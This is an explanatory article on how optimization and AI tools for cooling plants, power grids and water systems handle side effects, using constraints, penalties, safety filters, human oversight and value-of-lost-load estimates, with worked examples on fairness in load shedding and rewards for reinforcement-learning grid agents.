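# Side-effect tradeoffs when AI optimizes energy, water and emissions

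## What is a side effect, and how can a limit on harm be written into an optimizer?

Operators of power grids, reservoirs, cooling plants, traffic signals and flight paths now rely on optimization software, which compares possible decisions and selects the one that scores best on a stated measure, usually cost, energy use or emissions. Any such measure leaves out some consequences. A cooling plant that minimizes its electricity bill may take a lot of water from a local river, and a route planner that minimizes fuel may send aircraft over a town at night. AI safety researchers call such consequences side effects. Engineers and economists studied the same problem long before them and developed the usual tools for limiting the harm, constraints and penalties.

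### The parts of an optimizer

An optimizer has four parts. The decisions are whatever it can set, such as how hard each chiller runs or how much water a dam releases. The objective is the quantity it minimizes or maximizes. The constraints rule out certain plans. The model of the world predicts each plan's consequences, and the optimizer uses those predictions to evaluate the objective and check the constraints, because nobody can measure a plan's consequences before carrying it out.

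In symbols, the optimizer looks for the decision x with the smallest f(x) among those for which g(x) ≤ ε. Here f is the objective, g is the limited quantity, such as litres of water, and ε is the limit. A decision that meets every limit is called feasible.

Suppose a cooling plant can run the next hour in two ways. Plan A uses 100 kWh of electricity and 300 litres of water, and Plan B uses 120 kWh and 100 litres. If the objective is to minimize the electricity bill and electricity costs $0.10 per kWh, A costs $10 and B costs $12, so the optimizer selects A. The extra 200 litres don't affect the choice because the objective leaves out water. This has the same effect as pricing water at zero, so the optimizer would select A even if A used 300,000 litres.

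A conventional solver can do this comparison without machine learning, using formulas that an engineer wrote. A learned model, which is fitted to data, may supply the predictions, or it may replace the solver and turn sensor readings directly into settings. Many plants also follow fixed rules, such as "start the second chiller above 30 degrees". When something goes wrong, engineers need to know which of these determined the setting, because retraining a forecasting model will not fix a bad rule.

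### Forecasts, advice and control

Forecasting software only makes predictions, such as of tomorrow's electricity demand, and people or other programs decide how to respond. An advisory system recommends an action that a person takes or rejects. Under closed-loop control, the software carries out its own decisions without a person approving each one.

Amodei, Olah and colleagues argued in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), an early research agenda for the field, that software that only makes recommendations has fairly limited potential to cause harm, while software that directly controls something like an industrial process can cause harm that people cannot necessarily correct or oversee. That seems right as a rule of thumb, but the boundary is not sharp. A demand forecast that is too low can leave a grid short of power plants even if nobody accepted a bad recommendation. And if an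 operator accepts every recommendation, an advisory system effectively becomes closed-loop control.

Grid, rail and air-traffic specialists use a slightly different division. *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures* (Leyli-abadi, Bessa and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes full human control with AI assistance, joint decision-making, and full AI control. Under full AI control, an operator directs a set of autonomous functions and can fall back to finer manual control after a fault. The paper's example of full human control is GridOptions, a tool in the control room of a transmission operator (a company that runs high-voltage lines). It checks for overloaded lines up to 24 hours ahead and lists several plans for relieving them, with the advantages and disadvantages of each, and people then choose a plan and carry it out.

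### Side effects, externalities and tradeoffs

A side effect is a consequence of the optimizer's choice that its objective does not count. Amodei and colleagues attributed the danger to narrow objectives. A designer who scores only one aspect of a large environment is in effect indifferent to the rest, so the optimizer may cause major disruption for a tiny gain. In the cooling plant the gain was $2, but the optimizer would have made the same choice for two cents.

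Other definitions differ on whether unavoidable harm counts. Victoria Krakovna, a research scientist at DeepMind, described a side effect on the AI safety research podcast AXRP as an impact that is unnecessary for achieving the objective. Her example is a robot that crosses a room and breaks a vase it could have walked around. By that test only 200 of plan A's 300 litres count, because the plant can do the same cooling with 100 under plan B. *Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems* (Saisubramanian, Zilberstein and Kamar, 2020) includes unavoidable harm as well. A self-driving car that minimizes travel time may splash pedestrians as it speeds through puddles, and if every road to the destination has puddles, some of the splashing is unavoidable but still a side effect. The broader definition suits infrastructure better, because a river loses the same water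 whether or not a better plan existed.

Any definition of a side effect still requires judgement about which effects matter. Krakovna doubts that a measure of side effects can be useful without accounting for human values. Taking 200 litres of water from a full reservoir does less harm than taking 200 litres from a stream in a drought. Some side effects are even welcome, such as waste heat that warms a neighbour's greenhouse.

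Economists use the related term "externality", which *What Are Externalities?* (Helbling, 2010) explains as a large effect on people outside a transaction that the price does not capture. A side effect is instead defined by what the objective function leaves out, so an effect can be one without being the other. If the plant's owner pays a water bill that the programmer forgot to include, plan A has a side effect but no externality, because the owner bears the cost. Conversely, if a utility adds a charge for smoke to its software's objective although no market charges for smoke, the people downwind still suffer an externality, but the smoke is not a side effect because the objective includes it.

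A tradeoff is a harm that the designer knew about and accepted at some rate of exchange. Suppose the designer prices water at half a cent per litre. Plan A now costs $11.50 and plan B $12.50, so A is still cheaper. The river is no better off, but the designer has chosen a price that other people can question. An unavoidable side effect becomes a tradeoff as soon as anyone notices it. Saisubramanian and colleagues point out that the harm and the goal are often measured in different units, so balancing them requires information from the people affected about what they will tolerate.

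### Limits inside the optimizer

A **hard constraint** is a limit that the chosen plan may not break, however much breaking it would save. With a cap of 200 litres, plan A is infeasible, so the optimizer chooses plan B at any price of electricity or water.

The cap also has a shadow price, the amount by which the objective would improve if the constraint were one unit looser. Suppose the plant can split the hour between the two plans. Under the 200-litre cap, the cheapest schedule is half an hour of each, which uses 110 kWh and 200 litres and costs $11. Raising the cap to 201 litres lets the plant run slightly more of plan A and lowers the bill to $10.99, so the shadow price is one cent per litre. This equals the water price at which the two plans tie, since 10 + 300p = 12 + 100p gives p = $0.01. A cap therefore implies a price on the harm even when nobody has set one. A 400-litre cap has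 a shadow price of zero because plan A already fits under it.

The shadow price measures what the limit costs the plant, not the value of the water to the river. According to the documentation of Analytica, a modelling program, the shadow price holds only for small changes and only where decisions can vary continuously. If the plant must run A or B for the whole hour, the bill stays at $12 until the cap rises to 300 litres, then drops by $2 at once.

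A hard constraint guarantees only that the predicted plan respects the limit. If the model underestimates water use on hot days, the real plant will exceed the cap on those days. The constraint also gives the optimizer no reason to use less than the 200 litres allowed. Sometimes no feasible plan exists. A cap of 90 litres, for example, excludes both A and B while the building still needs cooling. Saisubramanian and colleagues describe a planner that first looks for a plan that leaves alone every feature of its surroundings it is unsure it may alter. If there is no such plan, it asks a person which of those features it may alter. An extension of the method stops work when harm is unavoidable. A grid or a hospital's cooling system cannot do this, because stopping also hurts people.

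Real systems therefore tend to soften their hard limits. ERCOT, which operates most of the Texas grid, explains how it does this in its *Methodology for Setting Maximum Shadow Prices for Network and Power Balance Constraints* (2025). Its dispatch program, a conventional optimizer, sets the output of power plants at least cost while keeping the flow on each line under a limit. The cost of relieving an overloaded line by one more megawatt, called the shadow price, rises as the program turns to less suitable plants. ERCOT caps this price, generally at between $2,800 and $5,251 per megawatt, depending on the kind of limit and the voltage. Once the price reaches the cap, the program lets the flow exceed the limit, and staff take over. They may reroute power, start more plants or plan load shedding, which means deliberately cutting off some customers to keep the rest of the grid running.

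The caps exist because some limits are extremely expensive to meet by dispatch alone. In one of ERCOT's examples, the available plants have little effect on the line, so the cap would have to be $100,000 to call on plants asking $2,000 per megawatt-hour. Prices at some other points on the grid could then rise by $50,000 per megawatt-hour. A line limit in Texas therefore looks like a hard constraint, but past a certain point it works like a penalty, whose size the state's utility commission has to approve.

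A **penalty** adds a cost to the objective for each unit of harm. The optimizer then avoids a unit of harm whenever avoiding it costs less than the penalty, but no particular level of harm is guaranteed. Below one cent per litre, the cooling plant runs plan A for the whole hour, and above one cent it runs plan B. At exactly one cent, every mixture of the two plans costs $13, so no penalty reliably produces the 200 litres that the cap did.

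The effect of a fixed penalty also depends on other prices. With a water penalty of $0.012 per litre, plan B costs $13.20 and plan A costs $13.60, so the optimizer chooses plan B. If electricity then rises to $0.15 per kWh, plan A costs $18.60 and plan B costs $19.20. The optimizer switches back to plan A, and water use triples even though the penalty hasn't changed.

*Position* (Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien, 2025) argues against using fixed penalties to train neural networks, and much of the argument also applies to limits on side effects. One of its examples is to minimize cos x, for x between 0 and π/2, while keeping sin x at or below some level between 0 and 1. The best x puts sin x exactly at that level. But any penalty below 1 on sin x puts the minimum at π/2, which breaks the limit, and any penalty above 1 puts it at 0, which gives up far more of the objective than the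 limit requires. Even a penalty equal to the correct shadow price fails here. Fixed penalties are also slow to tune. In an experiment where a network had to lose half its parameters, finding a workable penalty took seven full training runs, while a method that targets the constraint directly can do it in one.

Their third objection matters most for public infrastructure. An outsider can check whether the plant stays under a cap of 200 litres, and raising the cap to 250 is visible. Lowering a penalty from 1.2 cents to 0.9 has a similar effect but can pass for routine adjustment. As a remedy, Ramirez and colleagues illustrate a penalty that automatically rises while the system exceeds the limit and falls while the system is below it. In the cooling plant, the penalty would climb from zero and then fluctuate around one cent.

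There is also a decent case for penalties. *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021), a textbook, recommends them as a good way to satisfy constraints approximately and calls them much more robust in practice than exact methods. An optimizer with a penalty always produces a plan for the plant, and every litre saved improves the plan's score. Ramirez and colleagues confine their argument to non-negotiable requirements.

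A **strict order of priorities** ranks goals and lets a lower goal matter only among plans that do equally well on the higher ones. This avoids putting a price on harm, but if the electricity bill comes first, saving one cent outweighs any quantity of water. If water comes first, the plant uses plan B however dirty or expensive the extra electricity is. Saisubramanian and colleagues loosen the order by adding a slack, a set amount by which the system may fall short of its best result on the main task in order to reduce side effects. With the bill first and a slack of 10 percent, the plant can spend up to $11, and it again runs each plan for half an hour. They consider the method unsuitable where side effects threaten safety, because the task still comes first.

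| Rule for water | Choice | Electricity bill | Water |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not counted | A | $10 | 300 litres |
| Penalty of $0.005 per litre | A | $10 | 300 litres |
| Penalty of $0.02 per litre | B | $12 | 100 litres |
| Cap of 200 litres, no mixing | B | $12 | 100 litres |
| Cap of 200 litres, mixing allowed | Half A, half B | $11 | 200 litres |
| Bill first, 10 percent slack, mixing allowed | Half A, half B | $11 | 200 litres |
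| Cap of 90 litres | No feasible plan | – | – |

A **chance constraint** is a limit that must hold with a stated probability. It suits quantities that depend on the weather, for which an absolute limit may be impossible or ruinously expensive to guarantee. If the plant must stay under 200 litres with 99 percent probability in each hour, it may exceed the cap in about 88 of the 8,760 hours in a year. The constraint does not limit the size of the excess, and if forecast errors bunch together, most of those 88 hours could fall in a single heat wave. The probability is also a model's estimate, and it is least reliable for rare events because they have the least data. Commercial aviation applies a related idea far more strictly. It requires proof of safety for any failure more likely than one in a billion flight hours, according to *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote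 and colleagues, 2021).

All four forms can limit only the harms that somebody has listed first. To catch unlisted harms, researchers have proposed impact regularizers, which penalize change to the world in general.

### Safeguards outside the optimizer

Engineers often put a second, simpler controller between the optimizer and the equipment rather than rely on the optimizer alone for safety. The second controller passes commands through unchanged unless they would lead to an unsafe state, in which case it replaces or modifies them. Hobbs and colleagues call this run time assurance. In one common version, the Simplex architecture, a monitor switches control from the optimizer to a verified backup controller. Other versions compute the smallest change that makes the command safe.

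In their opening example, the main controller is a human. In May 2016 a student pilot in an F-16 fighter passed out in a turn of nearly 9 g, and the aircraft fell from above 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in under ten seconds. An automatic system then rolled the wings level, pulled up and recovered less than 3,000 feet above the ground. The system extrapolated the flight path, compared it with a terrain map and flew a fixed manoeuvre, all without a learned model.

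Such a controller has to act before the limit is reached, and the hard part is working out how early. A car two feet from a wall at 100 miles per hour hasn't hit it yet, but cannot stop in time. In the simplest model, with braking at one unit of deceleration, a vehicle at distance d from the wall is safe only below a speed of √(2d). Similarly, a server hall that is still under its temperature limit will exceed it if the hall is heating faster than the chillers can respond.

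If the backup is correct, the system is guaranteed to stay in the safe region for all time, whatever the main controller does, even if that controller is a neural network nobody can verify. But the proof applies to a model of the equipment, and Hobbs and colleagues are clear that the guarantee lapses when the real equipment differs far enough from the model. Bad inputs can also defeat the monitor. If it reads the same broken sensor as the optimizer, it will pass the optimizer's bad command, and the F-16 system needs separate integrity checks so that a navigation fault cannot make it roll upside down and pull into the ground. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026), a survey of systems that plan with learned predictions, adds that a safety filter can limit the behaviour it has authority over without certifying the learned model behind it.

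False alarms do damage too. One pilot told researchers that a single unnecessary pull-up would probably lead pilots to switch the F-16 system off, so its designers accepted very few false alarms. A lift door, by contrast, should reopen at the slightest sign that someone is in the way.

For side effects, the main weakness of these filters is their narrow scope. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) notes that they mostly check for local problems such as collisions, not whether a command leaves enough budget to finish the trip. Similarly, a cooling plant's filter could approve every command in July because each one was safe for the servers, even as the plant used up its water allowance for the summer.

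The other outside safeguard is a person, and the form of oversight matters a great deal. *Resilience Meets Autonomy* (Sharma and Pursiainen, 2026) describes four modes of oversight for critical infrastructure. In the first, software acts without routine human involvement, which the paper accepts for jobs such as balancing load on a grid within milliseconds, where people are too slow. A person "on the loop" supervises and can interrupt. A person "in the loop" must approve an action before it happens, which the paper recommends for high-consequence steps such as restoring service. A person "in command" sets the goals and limits within which the software works. The paper identifies the difference between override and approval as the crucial one. If nobody reacts, an action subject to override goes ahead, while an action that needs approval waits.

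Neither guarantees a good decision. Sharma and Pursiainen note that stress, information overload and bias degrade human judgement in a crisis, which is also when software is most likely to meet conditions outside its training. They add that a steady stream of alerts can overwhelm operators. Overriding a system can also remove protection. F-16 pilots can turn off the recovery system, and they trusted it partly because they had that option.

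A person can also catch only the side effects that the display shows. If an operator's screen lists plan A at $10 and plan B at $12 but leaves out water use, the operator will approve plan A.

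## How do the tools that run electricity grids account for human welfare?

Grid software represents people mostly as megawatts of demand. If supply falls short, each missing megawatt-hour adds a fixed penalty to the total that the software minimizes. Engineers also keep a separate list of customers, such as hospitals, whose power they try not to cut. Most decisions about who gets electricity still come from conventional solvers, fixed rules and human operators. Machine learning mainly provides forecasts for them, although a few control rooms now use it for more than that.

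### What AI does in grids in 2026

Grid operators routinely use machine learning for forecasting. At ERCOT, the Texas operator, one machine-learning tool predicts how much energy the state's batteries will hold, and another predicts the demand of large customers that can change their consumption quickly. According to ERCOT's *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025), both tools update every hour, forecast up to a week ahead and average the predictions of several models. The paper lists machine learning for real-time power-flow optimization only as a possible future use. ERCOT was still developing a machine-learning tool to catch errors in the data that feed its dispatch program, because its rule-based checks can miss an error for more than six months.

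Utilities also use AI to forecast demand and to decide which equipment to maintain first, as Wilden reported in *Utilities turn to AI to manage rising power demand — from AI* (2026), but outputs that nobody can audit are holding back wider use.

Swissgrid, which runs the Swiss transmission grid, lets its own AI tool buy control energy without human approval. Control energy is extra or reduced generation at short notice, used to keep supply equal to demand and the frequency at 50 hertz. According to Steiner's *Artificial intelligence in grid operations*, the tool began as an advisory system that operators hardly used, partly because it took too much of their time. Swissgrid brought interns into the control centre to raise the usage rate. Then, between January and May 2025, it turned the tool into an autopilot that predicts the coming imbalance, picks the cheapest offers and activates them.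 Operators regularly check the results afterwards. This is closed-loop control in daily use on a national grid, though for one narrow task. Steiner gives no figures for savings or errors. If the tool always takes the cheapest offer, as Steiner writes, a plant's emissions affect the choice only through the price it offers.

The California Independent System Operator uses language models to help review requests to take power plants and lines out of service, usually for maintenance, but people make the final decisions. The operator oversees reliability for much of the western United States. It receives more than 700 new requests every day, and reviewing them takes about 40 hours of analysts' time. Khuhro reports in *Generative and Agentic AI in Grid Operations* that a set of language-model agents now checks over 500 next-day requests in under eight minutes each night and flags anomalies before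 the reviewers start work. Khuhro is an executive at OATI, the company that built the system, and the eight-minute figure measures its speed, not how many dangerous requests it misses. When an audience asked a panel of developers about missed events, part of their answer was that human reviewers provide a second check. That check becomes weaker if reviewers start looking only at what the software flags.

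GridMind, a prototype from the US government's Argonne National Laboratory, is further from daily use. An operator asks a question in plain language, and language models pass it to specialized agents, such as one that schedules power plants and one that simulates hurricane damage. Conventional, tested programs compute all the numbers because language models tend to make things up. The paper *GridMind* reports consistently correct results on standard test models of grids, not in a live control room.

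Other projects concern planning. PJM, a grid operator in the eastern United States, and the utility Duke Energy use AI to speed up parts of the connection process for new plants, according to Canary Media's *These AI tools could help get clean power onto the grid faster*. ERCOT is working with MIT on machine learning for the same purpose, as Walton reported in *Machine Learning Curves* (2026). Researchers are also building language-model agents for engineering studies, such as *AgentiGrid* (2026), and tests for those agents, such as *PowerAgentBench-SS* (2026). A mistake in a planning study can still hurt people, but engineers have months to find it.

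How much authority it is reasonable to give AI depends on what a mistake would do. *Adoption of AI in the Utility T&D Sector* (Stewart, Yockey and colleagues, 2025) suggests that customer energy reports can be heavily automated, while high-consequence actions, such as autonomous protection, in which equipment disconnects a faulty line, may need a manual fallback.

### The dispatch problem

Dispatch means deciding how much each power plant produces. The standard problem has plants numbered i and districts numbered j. For each hour, the program chooses the output pᵢ of every plant and the unserved energy uⱼ, which is what customers in district j want but do not get. It looks for the plan with the lowest value of

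Σ cᵢpᵢ + V Σ uⱼ

where cᵢ is the plant's cost per megawatt-hour and V is the value of lost load, the money value of one megawatt-hour that customers wanted and did not get. The plan also has to meet these constraints:

- **Power balance.** Total output equals the demand served plus losses on the lines: Σ pᵢ = Σ (dⱼ − uⱼ) + losses, where dⱼ is the demand in district j.
- **Line limits.** The flow fₗ on each line l stays within its capacity: |fₗ| ≤ Fₗ.
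- **Single-failure security.** The flows must also stay within limits after the failure of any one component k, such as a line or a generator: |fₗ(k)| ≤ Fₗ for every l and k. Engineers call this N-1 security.

Each plant also has a minimum and a maximum output, and no district can lose more than it asked for.

The first constraint makes the program count any shortage, and V sets the most it will spend per megawatt-hour to avoid one. If V is $35,000 per megawatt-hour and a typical plant costs $50, the program will run a plant 700 times as expensive as usual before it leaves anyone without power. The exact size of V therefore makes no difference on an ordinary day, but it matters in a shortage and in planning studies that weigh the cost of a new plant or line against the outages it would prevent.

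The single-failure security rule can itself cause a shortage. Suppose a town's only supply is two identical lines that can each carry 100 MW. Together they could carry 200 MW, but if one failed, the other would have to carry the whole flow, so the rule limits the pair to 100 MW. If the town's demand is 120 MW, the program cuts off 20 MW, however high V is, to guard against a failure that may never happen. An operator might prefer to run the risk for an hour, but the program's hard constraint rules that out.

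MISO, which operates the grid in much of the central United States, softens its line limits with penalty curves, much as ERCOT does with its price caps. *IMM Quarterly Report Fall 2025* (2026), by MISO's independent market monitor, Potomac Economics, describes a transmission emergency in the southern part of the grid in mid-September 2025. Operators started 700 MW of generation and ordered four large plants, one of them nuclear, to change their output outside the normal dispatch. The monitor credited their quick action with preventing load shedding, or deliberate blackouts. But the manual orders continued long after the failed line returned to service and led to $800,000 in compensation payments. The monitor concluded that better penalty curves would have handled the overloads at substantially lower cost.

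### Where people appear in the problem

The formula includes a person's need for electricity in demand, dⱼ. Demand counts what people try to use, which is not always what they need. If a family leaves its air conditioner off in a heat wave because it cannot afford the bill, its demand is low, so the formula records no unserved energy.

Human welfare also enters through lists of protected customers, which are usually kept outside the optimizer. When Texas runs short of electricity, transmission companies decide which circuits to disconnect. The consulting firm Brattle surveyed Texans for ERCOT, and its *Value of Lost Load Study for the ERCOT Region* (2024) reports that many customers for whom an outage would be dangerous may be on circuits that these companies protect. Brattle could not check how many are, because respondents reported their own status. Protection by circuit is also crude,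 since someone next door to a hospital may keep power while someone two streets away who depends on an oxygen machine loses it.

Large factories connected directly to the transmission system have similar protection for a different reason. Power companies could cut them off but generally don't, even in long and deep shortages, because their procedures focus on the local circuits that supply homes and smaller businesses. This practice favors factories over households even if nobody decided that a factory's power matters more.

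The fastest load shedding follows a fixed rule rather than an optimization. When grid frequency drops too far, relays disconnect preselected circuits, because neither a person nor a large calculation could respond in time. *Value of Lost Load (VOLL)*, from the Alaska Center for Energy and Power, notes that planners can use the value of lost load to assess the economic impact of these cuts.

Demand response lets an operator reduce consumption without disconnecting anyone, by lowering or shifting customers' use on request or by remote control. The model can include comfort as a constraint, such as a maximum indoor temperature of 26°C. If a house starts at 24°C and warms by 1.5 degrees an hour with the cooling off, the program can interrupt the cooling for 80 minutes. A badly insulated house that warms by 3 degrees an hour from the same temperature reaches the limit in 40 minutes. If the program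 instead interrupts cooling for 80 minutes in every house, the badly insulated one reaches 28°C. A temperature limit therefore protects people better, but it needs a working sensor in each home.

The right to opt out protects people whose needs the model doesn't include, such as a sick child, but it leaves the operator unsure how much demand will fall. If 10,000 homes can each give up 1 kW and a fifth of them opt out, the program cuts demand by 8 MW instead of 10. The right is least convenient to the operator during an emergency, and a Colorado utility suspended it for thousands of households during one in August 2022.

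### The value of lost load

The Danish Energy Agency's *Et dansk estimat for Value of Lost Load* (2025) explains that EU law defines the value of lost load as an estimate of the highest electricity price that customers are willing to pay to avoid an outage. There is no market for avoiding a single blackout, so researchers have to estimate the price. They can ask people what they would pay, observe what people spend on backup power, divide economic output by electricity use, or collect data on the costs of real outages.

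Brattle's Texas study surveyed households and businesses. Households read a description of an outage and imagined a company that could supply backup power for that outage alone. They then said whether they would buy it at a given price. Those who refused a high price got a lower offer, and those who accepted a low price got a higher one. Brattle varied the outage's season, starting time, length and advance warning, and fitted a statistical model to the answers. Businesses instead estimated what each outage would cost them.

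The average household would pay $7.03 to avoid an hour without power. Brattle divided such sums by the electricity that customers would have used, to get a value per megawatt-hour:

| Customers | 1-hour outage | 4-hour outage | 8-hour outage | 16-hour outage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Homes | $3,964 | $2,039 | $1,407 | $1,091 |
| Small businesses | $666,907 | $253,454 | $195,591 | $239,280 |
| Medium and large businesses | $22,721 | $8,064 | $6,507 | $9,463 |
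| All of ERCOT | $35,685 | $13,340 | $10,435 | $13,581 |

ERCOT recommended a rounded $35,000 for planning. The estimate has a 95 percent confidence interval from about $25,000 to $53,000. Excluding the large customers that companies rarely cut off raises the average to $61,394, which Brattle notes may be the more relevant figure for judging investments that prevent load shedding.

The value per megawatt-hour is very high for small businesses partly because their losses are divided by the small amount of electricity they would have used. A shop that loses $1,000 in an hour and would have used 1.5 kWh has a value of about $667,000 per megawatt-hour. NERA's *Study on the Value of Lost Load (VoLL) in Great Britain*, published in 2026, found the same kind of distortion between seasons. People there mind a power cut more in winter, but they also use more electricity then, so the winter value per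 megawatt-hour is lower than the summer one. NERA's overall figure is £23,271 per megawatt-hour, almost the same as the £23,575 from a 2011 study in the same prices. It has barely changed because the compensation people would accept for a short outage and the amount of electricity they use have both fallen. NERA asks whether it is time to stop quoting the value per megawatt-hour.

Willingness to pay depends on income, which is a more serious problem for a tool meant to protect people. Brattle notes in its review of earlier studies that low values may reflect a lower ability to pay. In the Texas survey, households with a medical need for power would pay more than others to avoid a short outage, but the difference disappeared for longer ones. The medical danger presumably grows the longer an outage lasts, so the survey cannot be measuring it well. Brattle also contacted households only by email,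 and about 3 percent of them completed the survey. It reweighted the answers by income, health needs and other characteristics and found little change, which is reassuring, but reweighting cannot correct for unrecorded differences.

Official values of lost load also differ because they serve different purposes. MISO uses its value to set prices during shortages, which gives companies a reason to buy fuel and prepare in advance. MISO (2024) recommended raising it from $3,500 to $10,000 per megawatt-hour, and the federal regulator approved the increase in April 2025, according to RTO Insider's *FERC Approves Increase in MISO Value of Lost Load to $10K* (2025). ERCOT's figure is three and a half times as high, but it is used for planning, so the ratio doesn't measure how much more harm an outage does in Texas.

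### Two districts and one shortage

Optimizing an average can produce an unfair result even when the average is measured perfectly. Suppose districts A and B each have a demand of 50 MW for an hour, but the supply is only 80 MW, and 4 percent of any power sent to B is lost on the way.

If the program serves A in full, 30 MW remains for B, of which 28.8 MW arrives, leaving B short by 21.2 MWh. Serving B in full takes 50/0.96 = 52.1 MW, which leaves 27.9 MW for A, so A is short by 22.1 MWh. At $35,000 per megawatt-hour, the program cuts B because that costs $742,000, while cutting A would cost about $773,000.

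Sharing the shortage doesn't improve the score either. B receives only 0.96 MWh for each megawatt-hour the program diverts from A, so the best-scoring plan puts the entire shortage on B. The formula doesn't account for past shortages, so the program will do the same next time. After ten such shortages, B has lost 212 MWh and A has lost nothing.

| Rule | A's shortage | B's shortage | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
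| One value for everyone | 0 | 21.2 MWh | 21.2 MWh |
| Serve B first | 22.1 MWh | 0 | 22.1 MWh |
| No district loses more than a quarter | 9.1 MWh | 12.5 MWh | 21.6 MWh |
| Equal cuts | 10.8 MWh | 10.8 MWh | 21.6 MWh |

Equal cuts total only 0.43 MWh more than the cuts in the cheapest plan, a difference of about $15,000 at the same value per MWh. The unfair plan is 2 percent cheaper, and it would still be cheaper if only a tenth of a percent of the power were lost on the way to B.

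A protected list does not fix this. If B has a hospital that uses 5 MW, the operator can reserve that amount from the 28.8 MW that B still receives. But the program still cuts B, and the rest of the district loses 47 percent of its power instead of 42.

Using separate values for different customers does change the result, but not necessarily for the better. If A consists of homes and B of medium and large businesses, cutting A costs about $88,000 and cutting B about $482,000 on the Texas figures, so the program always cuts the homes. New Zealand has moved some way towards local values. Its regulator has conceded that a single national average is unrealistic, according to The Good Oil's *Electricity Authority concedes outage costing tool may be out of date* (2026). Transpower, the national grid company, had already announced that it would use a separate estimate for each supply point, as the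 Security and Reliability Council noted in *How Consumers Value Avoiding Interruptions to Electricity Supply* (2021). Separate estimates are more accurate for planning, but where they rise with income, poorer places would rank lower.

Utilities usually share a power shortage by rotating outages, disconnecting one group of circuits for an hour and then another. By the Texas estimates, rotation is the more expensive option. Cutting 1 MW from one area for eight hours costs about $83,000 (8 × $10,435), while cutting 1 MW from eight areas for an hour each costs about $285,000 (8 × $35,685). A program that simply minimized these costs would leave the same area without power for all eight hours. Nobody proposes using the estimates that way, and utilities' procedures call for rotation regardless. Because the fairness comes from those procedures, anyone who automates load shedding has to build it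 into the program, by capping each district's losses or tracking whose turn it is. People also dispute whether lost power should be priced at all.

### How researchers reward learned grid agents

Some researchers want to replace some of these tools with reinforcement learning, in which a program, called an agent, learns by trial and error to maximize a numerical reward. They mainly want to use it for topology control, which means relieving an overloaded line by changing how lines, generators and customers connect inside a substation. This costs almost nothing because an operator only has to flip switches remotely. But a single large substation can have more than 65,000 configurations, and nobody has a practical way to find the best configuration for a whole grid.

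Most of this work uses Grid2Op, a simulator from the French transmission operator RTE that has also been used for a series of competitions called Learning to Run a Power Network. *Optimizing Power Grid Topologies with Reinforcement Learning* (2025) surveys the competitions, which began in 2019. *RL2Grid* (Marchesini, Donnot and colleagues, 2025) turned the simulator into a standard benchmark with advice from grid operators. An agent has to keep a simulated grid running for a month, in five-minute steps, while lines go out for maintenance and, in the harder versions, fail at random.

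At each step, the agent's reward is R = αS + βL + ηC. S is a constant for surviving the step. L adds up the spare capacity on all the lines, goes down when a line is overloaded and includes a fixed penalty for disconnected lines. C is a negative term for the cost of changing power plants' output and for energy losses. The weights α, β and η determine how much of one term offsets a loss in another. Since L is a sum, spare capacity on one line can also offset an overload on another.

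Standard algorithms did badly on all but the smallest grid. The table shows the average share of the month that the grid survived when PPO, a widely used learning algorithm, chose from 50 switching actions. In the last two columns, a fixed rule takes over whenever every line is below 95 percent of its capacity. The rule either does nothing or restores the original layout step by step.

| Simulated grid | PPO alone | With "do nothing" rule | With "restore layout" rule |
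|---|---|---|---|
| 14 substations | 0.74 | 0.99 | 0.97 |
| 36 substations, random failures | 0.06 | 0.17 | 0.29 |
| 118 substations, maintenance only | 0.07 | 0.13 | 0.18 |
| 118 substations, random failures and batteries | 0.04 | 0.18 | 0.28 |

Much of the improvement came from a simple rule that kept the learned agent from acting when nothing was wrong. Even so, the largest grid collapsed after about eight days on average. Marchesini and colleagues limited each training run to 48 hours and used ordinary algorithms, so longer training or better algorithms could improve these results.

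Marchesini and colleagues also tried adding safety constraints. One allows no steps in which generation falls short of demand or part of the grid becomes isolated. The other limits the total number of line overloads and forced disconnections. The learning algorithm discourages violations of both through penalties that adjust during training, similar to the automatic penalty for the cooling plant. On the smallest grid, the only one they tested this way, the constrained agents kept the grid running for less time than unconstrained agents, had more severe overloads, and still often broke the limits. They suspect that the constraints made the task too hard to learn.

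Later methods do better. *Physics Informed Reinforcement Learning with Gibbs Priors for Topology Control* (2026) narrows the agent's choice at each step to a shortlist, for example 512 of 66,978 possible actions on a grid with 36 substations. On that grid, it earned 95 percent of the reward of a greedy search, compared with 76 percent for PPO. It took less than a thousandth of a second per decision, while the greedy search took almost a fifth of a second. On a 14-substation grid, it matched the greedy search and lasted 2,017 steps, about a week. *Learning to Run Power Networks* (2026) adapts the approach of AlphaZero, a game-playing program that combines a neural network with a search through possible moves. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Runtime Safety Shielding for Power Grid Operation* (2026) puts a safety filter between the agent and the simulated grid, though its test episodes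 last at most 200 steps, or under 17 hours at five minutes a step.

These benchmarks leave out some engineering concerns. Marchesini and colleagues list single-failure security as future work, since random failures do not test every component. They also mention disagreement about how often operators can flip a switch without wearing it out.

The rewards leave out people almost entirely. The customers in the 36-substation grid are 37 points of demand, with no hospitals or homes. If an agent replaces power from a distant wind farm with power from a gas plant in a city, the reward includes the extra cost but not the smoke. Any shortage, whether of one megawatt or a thousand, gives the shortage constraint the same value and ends the episode. The agent therefore has a strong incentive to prevent blackouts, which is good for everyone on the grid, but it learns nothing about how to share a shortage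 it can't prevent. The shortage in districts A and B would end an RL2Grid episode at the first step, whichever district lost power.

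## How do the tools that allocate water account for people and rivers?

Water software protects people and rivers mainly through limits set in advance, such as a minimum flow below a dam or a cap on ammonia in treated sewage. People still decide how much water most dams release. Learned models control more in wastewater treatment, where they already run the air supply at more than 200 French plants. The limits work fairly well for the harms they cover, but they do much less to protect groundwater or to reduce a greenhouse gas that most treatment plants estimate instead of measuring.

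### Which decisions AI makes

The main recent change at dams is forecast-informed reservoir operations, in which managers keep or release water according to the weather they expect over the next few days as well as the rain that has already fallen. *Forecast Informed Reservoir Operations* (Talbot and Yeates, 2026) describes the programme at the US Army Corps of Engineers, which sets the flood rules for many American dams. In October 2025 the Corps approved its first operating manual with this flexibility, for Lake Mendocino in northern California. According to Russian River Flood Control, a local water district, the National Weather Service supplies five-day forecasts of river flow and a Corps manager decides how to respond. The Corps uses better forecasts to inform these decisions but does not have a learned model make them.

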